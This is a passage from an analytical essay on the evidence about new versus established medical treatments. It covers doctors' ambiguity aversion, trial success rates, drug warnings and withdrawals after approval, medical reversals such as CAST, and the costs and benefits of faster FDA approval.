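Doctors make many of these decisions for their patients or strongly influence them. Saposnik, Sempere and colleagues (2017), in *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis*, asked 96 Spanish neurologists what they would do in 20 imaginary cases. In some, a patient taking a drug for multiple sclerosis had a relapse, and a scan showed new damage to the brain. The researchers considered this a reason to move to a stronger drug. They found that 66 of the neurologists showed therapeutic inertia, defined as failing to make this change in at least one case.

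The neurologists also made nine choices like the one in Ellsberg's urn, each between a 50% chance of winning €400 and an unknown chance of winning the same amount. The 22 who always chose the known odds counted as highly averse to ambiguity. Of these, 19 (86%) showed therapeutic inertia, compared with 47 of the other 74 (64%).

In a second set of choices, one treatment offered a patient a 50% chance of surviving and the other an unknown chance. Of the 26 neurologists who were highly averse to ambiguity in these choices, 20 (77%) showed inertia, compared with 46 of the other 70 (66%). That difference could easily have been due to chance.

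Oddly, choices about money predicted medical decisions better than choices about survival did. The researchers suggest that ambiguity aversion may be easier to detect when money is at stake, or that the two tasks may have measured it differently. But the sample was also very small, and the researchers call their findings exploratory. If two fewer of the 22 neurologists in the money task had shown inertia, their rate would have been 77%, the same as in the survival task. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that high ambiguity aversion about money multiplied the odds of inertia by 7.4, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 39.

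Inertia wasn't always a mistake, either. The stronger drugs included natalizumab, which can lead to a fatal brain infection, so a neurologist who hesitated may have been thinking of a known risk. Only 29% of the neurologists showed inertia under the European Medicines Agency's criteria for changing drugs. At least one author worked for Roche, a drug company that could benefit if doctors changed treatments more readily.

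Experience may matter as much as temperament, because a doctor who has used a drug many times faces less ambiguity about its effects. Under most of the definitions, specialists in multiple sclerosis showed less inertia than general neurologists, and so did doctors who saw more patients with the disease.

### How disliking ambiguity can favour treatment

Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, show that a doctor's aversion to ambiguity can either discourage or encourage treatment, depending on what is uncertain. It discourages treatment when the doctor knows what is wrong but not how often the treatment works. It encourages treatment when the doctor knows what the treatment does but not how likely the patient is to have the disease.

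To see why, suppose the unknown probability has two equally likely estimates. A doctor who is neutral about ambiguity averages the option's value under each. One simple way to represent ambiguity aversion is to multiply the two values and take the square root, which, for a given average, gives a lower score the further apart they are.

In the first case, the patient is definitely ill, and the treatment works either 90% or 50% of the time. Successful treatment is worth 80 units of health, failed treatment 20, and no treatment 61. In the second case, the patient has either a 10% or a 50% chance of being ill. Without treatment, a healthy patient's state is worth 100 and a sick patient's 20. Treatment lowers the healthy patient's value to 84 because of side effects, and raises the sick patient's to 54.

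| What is uncertain | Option | Worth under each estimate | Neutral score | Ambiguity-averse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the treatment works | Treat | 74 or 50 | 62 | 60.8 |
| | Don't treat | 61 or 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Whether the patient is ill | Treat | 81 or 69 | 75 | 74.8 |
| | Don't treat | 92 or 60 | 76 | 74.3 |

In the first case, only the neutral doctor treats. In the second, only the ambiguity-averse doctor does, because treatment protects the patient against the worse possibility. Ambiguity aversion could therefore make a doctor slow to try a new drug on a patient with a firm diagnosis, but quick to give a familiar antibiotic to someone who may not need it.

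Sevim and Felder note that some researchers consider ambiguity aversion an irrational bias, while others think caution is right when nobody knows the true probabilities. In the first case above, however, caution leaves the average patient 1 unit of health worse off.

### The pull of new treatments

People don't always favour the standard treatment. *What determines patient preferences for treating low risk basal cell carcinoma* (Tinelli, Ozolins and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 174 British patients with a common, slow-growing skin cancer. The usual treatment was surgery, which had a 96% chance of removing the cancer completely and left a noticeable scar. The alternative was a cream, imiquimod. In each question, patients chose between the usual surgery, an imaginary operation and the cream. The options differed in cost, side effects and chance of success.

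When all those features were equal, patients valued the cream at £926 more than the usual operation. They valued each extra percentage point in the chance of removing the cancer at about £35. The average patient would therefore have accepted a drop of about 26 points in that chance, to roughly 70%, in order to have the cream.

This is good evidence against a universal preference for the status quo, but weaker evidence that people are drawn to novelty. A cream lets patients avoid an operation, which would be attractive even if the cream were an old treatment. The patients had also agreed to join a trial that assigned them to surgery or the cream at random, so people who insisted on the usual treatment were probably missing. More puzzlingly, patients valued the imaginary operation at £458 more than the usual one with the same features. They may have assumed that an alternative had some advantage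 the survey hadn't mentioned.

Advertising can encourage the assumption that newer treatments are better. The FDA designates some drugs for serious diseases as "breakthrough therapies" when early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The designation speeds up development and review, but a patient who hears the word "breakthrough" may think the drug has already proved better. Hospitals that advertise robotic surgery may benefit from a similar belief that the latest equipment must give better results.

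Researchers could test whether novelty itself attracts patients by reversing which treatment is new. They could ask patients to imagine that surgeons had used robots for fifty years, and that a hospital now advertised surgery by hand as a revolutionary operation with the same results. Patients who had preferred the robot because it was new would switch to surgery by hand, while those who still preferred the robot would have some other reason.

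Even if most people are wary of a new treatment, its first users tend to be the least wary. In Leong and colleagues' survey, 31.7% of people said they were very likely to take an mRNA vaccine that nobody in their country had yet taken. Such people can make a poor treatment popular before the evidence comes in, while others still refuse a good one. The vaccine studies suggest that people are mildly wary on average, and that this wariness is small compared with the real difference in effectiveness between vaccines. Giving people clear figures for benefits and harms, and saying how uncertain those figures are, should help both the eager and the wary.

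### The American cuts to mRNA research

Governments can favour old technology too. In August 2025 the US health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy said mRNA vaccines failed to protect effectively against infections of the upper airways, such as COVID-19 and flu. He wanted to spend the money on safer vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutated. Three months earlier, the department had announced a programme to develop vaccines from whole, chemically inactivated viruses, a method manufacturers had used for decades.

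In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Syra Madad calls the defunding a dangerous reversal of scientific progress that puts millions of lives at risk. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports experts' warnings that the cuts could set American science back. One reason for concern is that scientists can design an mRNA vaccine once they know a virus's genetic code, without growing the virus, which could save time in a pandemic.

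Kennedy had a point about infection, because COVID-19 vaccines' protection against it fades within months. But protection against severe illness, the main purpose of vaccination, lasts longer. Weak protection against infection would be a reason to prefer whole-virus vaccines only if they prevented infection better, and the early COVID-19 trials gave little evidence that they do.

People who make the safety argument confuse the age of a method with the record of a product. By 2025, doctors had given billions of doses of mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 and knew their main serious side effect, a rare inflammation of the heart that mostly affects young men. A new whole-virus vaccine would have safety data only from its trials. An old method can also produce a dangerous product. In the 1960s, researchers tested a vaccine made from inactivated respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung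 infections in babies. The vaccine made later infections worse, and two children died.

The same objection applies to mRNA vaccines against other diseases, which would also be new products. The department was therefore choosing between two sets of uncertain projects, and it could have divided the money between them. Charles Manski's argument for giving an uncertain treatment to only some patients is stronger here, because a government can fund several vaccine projects at once and drop those that fail. Putting most of the money into one method would make sense only if the department had good evidence that the other was much worse.

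The cuts withdrew public money but didn't ban the technology, and companies have continued to develop mRNA vaccines. BioPharma Dive reports that a panel of FDA advisers unanimously supported Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, and that a federal court blocked Kennedy's attempts to overhaul vaccine policy. A vaccine against many coronaviruses at once, one of the aims of the whole-virus programme, is still a long way off, whatever the method. *New NextGen Covid Vaccine Trials in Europe and the US* (Bastian, 2026) lists a new American trial of such a vaccine at the end of October, but it is only in phase 1.

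## How often new treatments beat old ones, and how often either proves harmful

Whether people are too wary of new treatments depends partly on how often those treatments prove better than the ones they would replace, and on how often doctors discover, after years of use, that a treatment is harmful or ineffective. Researchers have counted both, but each count covers only some of the treatments patients choose between.

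### Slightly more than half

Researchers are more likely to publish a trial when its results are favourable, so a count based on medical journals would make new treatments look better than they are. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012), a review for the research network Cochrane, avoided this bias by using only complete series of trials, published or not. It covers two series of cancer trials, one of neurology trials and one of trials for many kinds of illness. Together, the four series contain 743 trials, all publicly funded, and 297,744 patients.

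On average, the new treatments did slightly better. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, was 0.91 for a trial's main outcome (99% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95) and 0.95 for death (0.92 to 0.98). The death rate was therefore about 5% lower with the new treatments. If 500 of every 1,000 patients died on the established treatment, about 482 would die on the new one.

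Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, slightly less than half did worse, and few did much better. These proportions hardly changed over five decades, despite advances in biology.

"Better" here means better on the main outcome, which often leaves out side effects. The largest of the four series covers American cancer trials, and HealthDay reports that 30% of them had a statistically significant result. Four in five of those results favoured the new treatment, so about 24% of the trials clearly favoured the new treatment, 6% clearly favoured the established one, and 70% had no clear winner. When the researchers who ran the trials weighed benefits against risks, they preferred the new treatment in 41% of comparisons. That figure is closer to what a patient wants to know, though it depends on the researchers' judgement and reflects only the harms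 they had seen by then.

### Why fair trials end close to even

Assigning patients to treatments at random is ethical only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition that researchers call equipoise. Patients apply a similar test. *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?* cites surveys in which fewer than 3% of patients would accept random assignment if one treatment had more than an 80% chance of being better. A new treatment that seems almost certain to be better or worse than the established one therefore seldom reaches a randomised trial.

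Djulbegovic and colleagues think this explains why the results are so even. They think new treatments have a small advantage because researchers spend years developing a treatment and know a good deal about it before the trial starts.

Equipoise allows for an uneven split. If new treatments won 70% of the time, there would still be enough doubt to justify most trials. The results are close to 50% because experts were about as unsure as they should have been, which wasn't guaranteed.

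The figure also applies only to treatments that have reached a randomised trial. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never get through phase 3, so an experimental drug at an early stage has much worse prospects. A treatment with an obvious, dramatic benefit may never need a trial. The four series include less than 1% of all randomised trials, and about 86% of the comparisons come from the American cancer series. The two series from outside cancer research had similar results, but they are small, so the figure is only a rough guide for someone choosing a new blood pressure pill.

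### Company trials and newer cancer drugs

Companies pay for most trials of new drugs. In an earlier analysis that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, 74% of published company trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 56% of those sponsored by governments and non-profits. Companies may do better because their drugs are better, but they may also compare them with weak alternatives or leave bad results unpublished.

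In 2004, to settle a lawsuit with the State of New York, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to put the results of all its trials online. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) used these results to compare 40 of GSK's cancer trials with 77 run by a publicly funded Canadian group. The new treatment did significantly better in 42% of GSK's comparisons and 25% of the Canadian ones.

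But about three-quarters of GSK's comparisons involved drugs for nausea, compared with 17% of the Canadian group's. Among the nausea drugs, the average benefit was almost the same in both sets of trials. The average effect on survival was also almost the same, with a hazard ratio of 0.91 in each set, and neither ratio was clearly different from no effect. Much of GSK's higher success rate therefore probably came from its choice of what to test. These were only one company's cancer trials, so the results may not apply to the whole industry.

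A 2013 update added company trials to the public ones, for a total of 860 trials and more than 350,000 patients. New treatments still did better just over half the time (Baier, 2013, *New treatments better than standard ones just over half the time*). Only 2 to 5% were breakthroughs. HealthDay gives 15% for the American cancer trials, presumably because those researchers defined a breakthrough less strictly. Small gains can still add up. Over the same decades, the cure rate for childhood leukaemia rose from zero to 80%.

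More recent cancer trials show a similar benefit, but also more serious adverse events among patients on the new drugs. *The Benefits and Risks of Receiving Investigational Solid Tumor Drugs* (Iskander, Moyer and colleagues, 2024) combined 128 trials of drugs that the FDA had not yet fully approved for the cancer in question. The hazard ratio for death was 0.92, which meant about five more weeks of life. Serious adverse events affected about 30% of patients in the comparison groups and 37% of those on the new drugs. A patient who cares about time out of hospital as well as survival could reasonably choose either treatment.

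Approved drugs look much better than this. *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)* reports a hazard ratio for death of about 0.76 in the pivotal trials, with serious adverse events 26% more common. Regulators screen out weak drugs, so a patient should expect more from an approved drug than from an experimental one. But regulators also approve some drugs whose trial results were good partly by chance, so 0.76 probably exaggerates the true benefit.

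### Harms that surface after approval

Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, so doctors keep finding serious harms after approval. The FDA can then add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, to the drug's official information. If the harm is bad enough, the drug comes off the market.

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) counted the new black box warnings and withdrawals among all new prescription drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*. Public Citizen's seven-year waiting rule is based on this study. Lasser and others later extended the count to drugs approved up to 2009, and The Hospitalist reports the results. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, and Fricker both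 describe a study of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, led by Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *How safe are new drugs?* covers Canada, and *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved on preliminary evidence.

| Drugs approved | Serious problems after approval | How long they took |
|---|---|---|
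| 548 in the US, 1975–1999 | 45 gained boxed warnings, 16 withdrawn | Half of withdrawals within 2 years; half of all changes within 7 |
| 748 in the US, 1975–2009 | 114 gained boxed warnings, 32 withdrawn | Half of boxed warnings after 12 years or more |
| 222 in the US, 2001–2010 | 61 boxed warnings, 59 other safety notices, 3 withdrawals | Median of 4.2 years to a drug's first event |
| 528 in Canada, 1990–2009 | 22 withdrawn, 19 of them clearly for safety | |
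| 52 cancer drugs in the US, 2011–2020 | 6 gained boxed warnings, 2 withdrawn for safety | Median of 2.2 years to the first safety action of any kind |

The raw counts understate the risk because some drugs had been on sale for only a year or two when the researchers stopped counting. In Lasser and colleagues' study, 56 drugs (10%) had gained a boxed warning or left the market. Adjusting for drugs' different times on the market, the researchers estimated that 20% would do so within 25 years, and that 4% of all drugs would be withdrawn. In Downing's study, about 31% of drugs had a safety event within ten years, but that figure includes safety notices less serious than a boxed warning.

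These figures also suggest how far the risk of a newly discovered problem falls as a drug ages. If 20% of drugs have a serious problem within 25 years and half of the problems appear in the first seven, the rate is about 1.4% a year at first and 0.6% a year after that. Withdrawals fall more sharply, from about 1% a year in the first two years to less than 0.1% a year later. A drug that has lasted seven years is therefore unlikely to leave the market, but doctors may well discover another serious problem with it. Age looks even less reassuring in the later American count, in which half of the boxed warnings took at least 12 years to appear.

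In the first study, the most common reasons for a warning or withdrawal were damage to the heart and circulation (21%), the liver (19%) and the blood (16%), followed by risks in pregnancy (11%). Some of these harms were already known. The maker of alosetron, a bowel drug, withdrew it because it could cut off the blood supply to the colon, a problem already seen in trials before approval. Warnings can also take years to reach similar drugs. Timolol, a heart drug, gained a warning in 1983 that stopping it suddenly could worsen heart disease. Two closely related drugs got the same warning in 1985 and 1987, and three others still had none in 2000. The delay before a warning therefore includes both the time doctors needed to discover the harm and the time companies and the FDA took to act on it.

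A boxed warning doesn't mean that a drug does more harm than good. The FDA suspended sales of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots and narrowed blood vessels, but let it return two months later for a narrower group of patients. Ponatinib was the only rare-disease drug in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* whose sales stopped for safety reasons. Doctors may have found fewer harms because few people take such drugs, or regulators may tolerate more harm when patients have no alternative.

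*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that these drugs, which are made from antibodies, received new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year. In most cases, the FDA had already issued a milder warning about the same harm. The rate of boxed warnings without an earlier, milder warning was 0.9% a year. Patients on a new drug can therefore often get some notice of a serious harm by checking for new warnings.

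All these studies count drugs rather than patients, but a withdrawal matters much more when millions of people have taken the drug. Nearly 20 million Americans had taken at least one of five drugs that came off the market between September 1997 and September 1998. Three of the five had been on sale for less than two years.

### Standard practices that failed when tested

An established treatment may be no better understood than a new one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that a leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser treatment or none, which the researchers call a reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed that it was better, and the rest were inconclusive. Two of the researchers, Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, call themselves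 medical conservatives.

Prasad told amednews (2013) that these practices "never worked", rather than having worked until something better replaced them, but that is too strong as a general claim. It also doesn't follow that 40% of standard medicine is useless, because researchers have little reason to test a practice that nobody doubts. The journal's choice of articles also affects the results. Of the 981 articles on new practices, 77% found the new one better, a far higher share than in the complete series that Djulbegovic and colleagues used. Editors at leading journals evidently favor surprising results, including both new treatments that work and old ones that don't.

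A larger search by Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found a lower rate. Of the 3,017 trials they reviewed, 1,644 tested established practices, and they counted 396 reversals among these (24%). *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in cancer journals (13%).

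Some of the reversals are convincing. Doctors used to put tight, thigh-length stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs, and national guidelines recommended this. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events affected 5% of the patients who wore stockings and 1% of the others.

Other reversals rest on weaker evidence. One concerns the sleeping pill zopiclone, and in the trial behind it 16 people took the pill and 12 took a placebo. Another concerns regular mammograms for women in their forties. In that trial, screening appeared to reduce deaths from breast cancer by 17%, but the result was compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so the trial neither proved a benefit nor ruled one out. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their list against systematic reviews,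 which confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%). For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a routine treatment was killing people. Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent deaths. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s tested this but were too small to give an answer.

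The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987. The researchers chose patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Two years later they stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

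An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the harm. Among 20 patients like those in the trial, a doctor would expect 1 or 2 deaths over ten months with the drugs and 0 or 1 without them. Doctors already feared sudden death in these patients, so a death looked like a failure to control the disease. Heart monitors also showed that the drugs were suppressing the extra beats as intended.

The practice was routine, but the drugs were fairly new. The FDA had approved flecainide only in 1985, for a more dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. CAST therefore supports testing any treatment, old or new, on the outcome that matters to patients, but it doesn't show that old drugs are more dangerous than people think.

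Doctors may also have applied the CAST results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against giving flecainide to people whose hearts are weak after a heart attack. But it argues that doctors have extended the ban to patients with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, who were not in CAST. If flecainide would help some of them, withholding it is a form of false rejection.

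### Tested or merely familiar

Decades of use are good at revealing some problems and bad at revealing others. Randomised trials have almost the opposite strengths.

| Problem | Years of ordinary use | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and distinctive harm, such as sudden liver failure | Usually reveal it | Usually too small |
| More cases of something patients already get, such as heart attacks | Easily hide it | Reveals it if large enough |
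| Harm that takes years to appear | May reveal it if someone makes the connection | Usually too short |
| No benefit | Easily hide it, because many patients recover anyway | Reveals it if large enough |

An old treatment that has done well in large trials has an advantage over a new one, because doctors have evidence from both the trials and long use. If nobody has tested an old treatment properly, its long record is a good reason to think that it has no common and distinctive harm, but a poor reason to think that it works. A new drug that has reduced deaths in a large trial may be better understood than an untested old treatment.

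Many treatments lack good evidence about their benefits or harms. *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,567 treatments and other interventions. Only 5.6% had a statistically significant benefit backed by high-quality evidence, according to Links Medicus' *We don't know whether most medical treatments work* (2022). The study's title is misleading, since a treatment without high-quality evidence may still be effective. The safety figures are more worrying. The reviews measured harms for only 577 of the interventions, and 127 of those (22%) had significant evidence of harm. The other 990 may appear safe only because their harms weren't measured.

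### Combining a base rate with a trial result

Suppose a trial finds that a new drug lowers the death rate by 25% compared with the established one. About 200 patients died during the trial, so chance could have affected the result, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 43% reduction. Djulbegovic and colleagues' review suggests that improvements as large as 25% are rare, so a doctor who knows how other new drugs have performed might estimate a smaller reduction.

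The second column of the table is a simple starting point based on their findings, in which slightly more than half of the drugs are better, few are much better, and the average reduction in the death rate is about 5%. The third column gives the chance of the trial's result if each possibility were true, relative to the chance in the top row. The last column is the product of these two columns, rescaled to add up to 100%.

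| True effect on the death rate | Share of new drugs | Relative chance of the trial's result | Probability after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| 10% lower | 45% | 0.43 | 61% |
| 5% higher | 45% | 0.056 | 8% |

The drug is now 92% likely to be better than the established one, up from 55% before the trial. But the best estimate of its benefit, the average of the three possibilities, is a reduction of about 13.5%, roughly half of what the trial found. The pivotal trials of approved cancer drugs in Switzerland found an average reduction of about 24%, so the estimates for some of those drugs should probably be lowered by a similar proportion. The adjustment is smaller when there is more evidence. If the trial had found the same 25% reduction with 800 deaths instead of 200, the best estimate would be about 23%.

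A doctor can then allow for undiscovered harms. In Lasser and colleagues' study, a new drug had about a 4% chance of eventually proving harmful enough to leave the market. If we assume, pessimistically, that such a harm kills 10 in every 1,000 users, a new drug adds an expected 0.04 × 10, or 0.4, deaths per 1,000 patients. This is a rough estimate of Fenyves's "risk tax" for new treatments.

If 100 of every 1,000 patients would die on the established drug, the new one should prevent about 13 of those deaths, and its added risk is small by comparison. If only 1 in 1,000 would die, the new drug should prevent about 0.13 deaths per 1,000, and its added risk is three times the benefit. The benefit and the added risk are equal when about 3 in 1,000 patients would die on the established drug. For patients at lower risk, the established drug is the better choice, provided it has been tested in good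 trials and isn't merely familiar.

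## What faster approval has saved and cost

Unlike a doctor, who can allow for undiscovered harms one patient at a time, a regulator has to decide how long all patients will wait for a new treatment while more evidence is gathered. Governments have changed that wait several times, and economists have used the changes to test whether regulators are too slow.

### The drug lag

In the decade after Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962, many new drugs reached patients in Britain well before patients in the United States. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called this the "drug lag". Among drugs introduced in either country from 1962 to 1971, he found that nearly four times as many were sold only in Britain as were sold only in the United States. As a result, Americans went without some useful drugs, but they also avoided practolol, a British heart drug that damaged some patients'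 eyes before its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the 1962 law had cost consumers. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier pattern to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He valued the missing drugs by what people had been willing to pay for earlier ones, then subtracted what the law had saved people from spending on drugs that didn't work. He concluded that the law had cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drugs would have.

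Critics mainly object that he attributed the whole decline to the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and two colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law for most of the 1960s. Over that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States without the law, then the law roughly halved the productivity of research, and other causes account for the rest of the decline.

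Peltzman also assumed that doctors soon learn which drugs work, so that sales are a good guide to a drug's value. The CAST trial showed that this assumption can be badly wrong, because it found that routinely prescribed heart drugs were killing patients.

### The user-fee law of 1992

The best evidence on speed comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications within six months if the drug offered a significant advance and within twelve months (later ten) if it did not. According to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ, the average review took 31 months for drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and less than 17 months for those approved from 1996 to 2001.

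Congress didn't change the legal standard for approval, so the law is a fairly good test of the effect of speed. But simple comparisons of drugs approved before and after it have given conflicting results. In 2005 Ernst Berndt and colleagues found that the share of new drugs withdrawn from the market hadn't changed. In a newer study, described in Wolfe's *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA’s drug approval* (2014), boxed warnings and withdrawals had become more common. Over those years the FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings, and companies were developing different kinds of drugs, so other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of speed.

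### Life-years gained and lost

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated how much people gained from getting drugs sooner. It used each drug's sales to estimate the drug's value to patients and its maker, then calculated how much of that value would have come later under the old review times. It converted the total into life-years at an implied rate of $100,000 each. The table below applies the same rate separately to companies' and consumers' gains.

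| Who gained | Estimated gain | Equivalent in life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | $7–11 billion | 70,000–110,000 |
| Consumers | $7–20 billion | 70,000–200,000 |
| Both | $14–31 billion | 140,000–310,000 |

By comparison, they estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 life-years to drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They call this an extreme upper limit because it assumes that the law caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

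The gap between the gains and the losses is smaller than it looks. The estimated gain of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life includes company profits, which are a real benefit but don't lengthen patients' lives. Consumers' share alone is still larger than the estimated loss, though at the low end by only a quarter. The gains are also amounts of money converted into years of life, not a count of people who lived longer, so a drug that sold well but did little for patients would add to them. The upper limit on the loss covers only withdrawn drugs and leaves out any extra harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

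### More adverse reactions after faster reviews

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, looked for that extra harm by counting the serious adverse reactions reported to the FDA for 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. She counted only reports from each drug's first two years on sale, so that a drug wouldn't look worse merely because it had been sold for longer. She compared drugs with fast and slow reviews, adjusting for how many people took each drug, how novel it was, and the age, sex and illnesses of its users.

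A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. After Olson controlled for review speed, it made little difference whether the FDA had reviewed a drug under the user-fee law. This suggests that any harm came from the shorter reviews rather than from the agency's reliance on industry money.

Her method depends on those adjustments because the FDA reviews drugs for severe diseases faster, and patients with severe diseases have more medical crises whatever they take. If her measures of illness missed some of that difference, faster reviews would look more dangerous than they are. Also, a report to the FDA doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction, and many real reactions go unreported.

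Olson's result can be roughly compared with the estimated gains in life-years. Doctors and patients reported 17,797 deaths among users of the 310 drugs, so 11% more would be about 2,000 deaths. If each person who died lost ten years of life, the total loss would be 20,000 life-years, well below the lowest estimate of consumers' gain. If the FDA heard about only one death in ten, the loss would be 200,000 life-years, which equals the highest estimate. Nobody knows the true reporting rate for these drugs, or how many of the reported deaths the drugs caused. Olson describes her finding as a trade-off and says the added risk has to be weighed against the benefits.

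Part of the risk came from losing other countries' experience. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, which covers drugs approved from 1990 to 2004, found fewer problems with drugs that had been on sale abroad for longer before the FDA approved them. During the drug lag, Americans learned from what happened to foreign patients, as they did with thalidomide. A country that approves a drug first has no such experience to draw on, and other countries learn from its patients instead.

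### Approvals just before the deadline

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compared the likelihood of approval before, at and after the review deadline. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the law, so reviewers were evidently timing approvals to meet the deadline.

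Carpenter and colleagues then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time, using 337 drugs from the years after the law. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suspect that staff rushing to meet the deadline gave too little attention to warnings and risk-management plans.

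FDA officials have disputed this work since an earlier version appeared in 2008. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, they said they couldn't reproduce the numbers and that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline. Carpenter had put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group. The two sides may have been using different deadlines, since a company can resubmit a rejected application and get a new one.

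Carpenter corrected some errors and kept his conclusion. In the new figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others, or about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%. A later re-analysis by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, *Time Enough for Safety*, found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but the criticism is serious because there were so few problem drugs.

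Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right, they haven't shown that fast reviews are dangerous, because their comparison group includes drugs that the FDA approved more quickly as well as ones it approved more slowly. The remedy for a rush before the deadline would be more reviewers or a deadline that staff can extend for a difficult drug. The FDA began to relax its deadlines in 2008.

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Philipson and colleagues added up the value of earlier access, while Olson and Carpenter counted safety problems without estimating what patients had gained. Faster reviews could have caused more adverse reactions and still have been worth it, and they probably were. A 31-month review includes a lot of waiting, and the National Academies observed that the growth in the FDA's staff under the law went largely into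 shortening reviews, so part of the time saved came from added labour. The law is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if regulators saved time by asking for fewer or shorter trials.

### Stents and other devices

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Matthew Grennan and Robert Town, 2020) examines that question for one medical device, the coronary stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. For many years a company could sell a stent in Europe after showing mainly that it was safe and performed as designed, while the FDA required a clinical trial of how well it worked. New stents therefore reached European patients earlier, but with less evidence of how well they worked.

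Many companies sold a stent in Europe while testing it for the American market. This let Grennan and Town see how European doctors responded as the results came in. Doctors changed how much they used the stents in these trials, in a pattern that suggested they were learning which ones were better. The two economists then built a model in which more testing helps doctors choose but also costs money and delays access. American requirements came out about as strict as they should have been, and Europe would have gained from more testing. (The European Union has since tightened its rules.)

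An earlier version of the study estimated that better monitoring after approval could raise the total benefit by up to 24% if the monitoring produced information as good as a trial's. That condition is hard to meet because doctors don't choose stents for patients at random.

Parker Rogers, another economist, reached a more favourable view of light regulation in *Regulating the Innovators*. The FDA sorts devices into classes by risk and sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower class with easier requirements. Rogers compared these types with similar ones that were not reclassified. After a type was moved, companies introduced more and better devices, new firms entered the market, and procedures using the devices became cheaper. Rates of serious injury and death from defective devices did not rise measurably, and for some types they fell.

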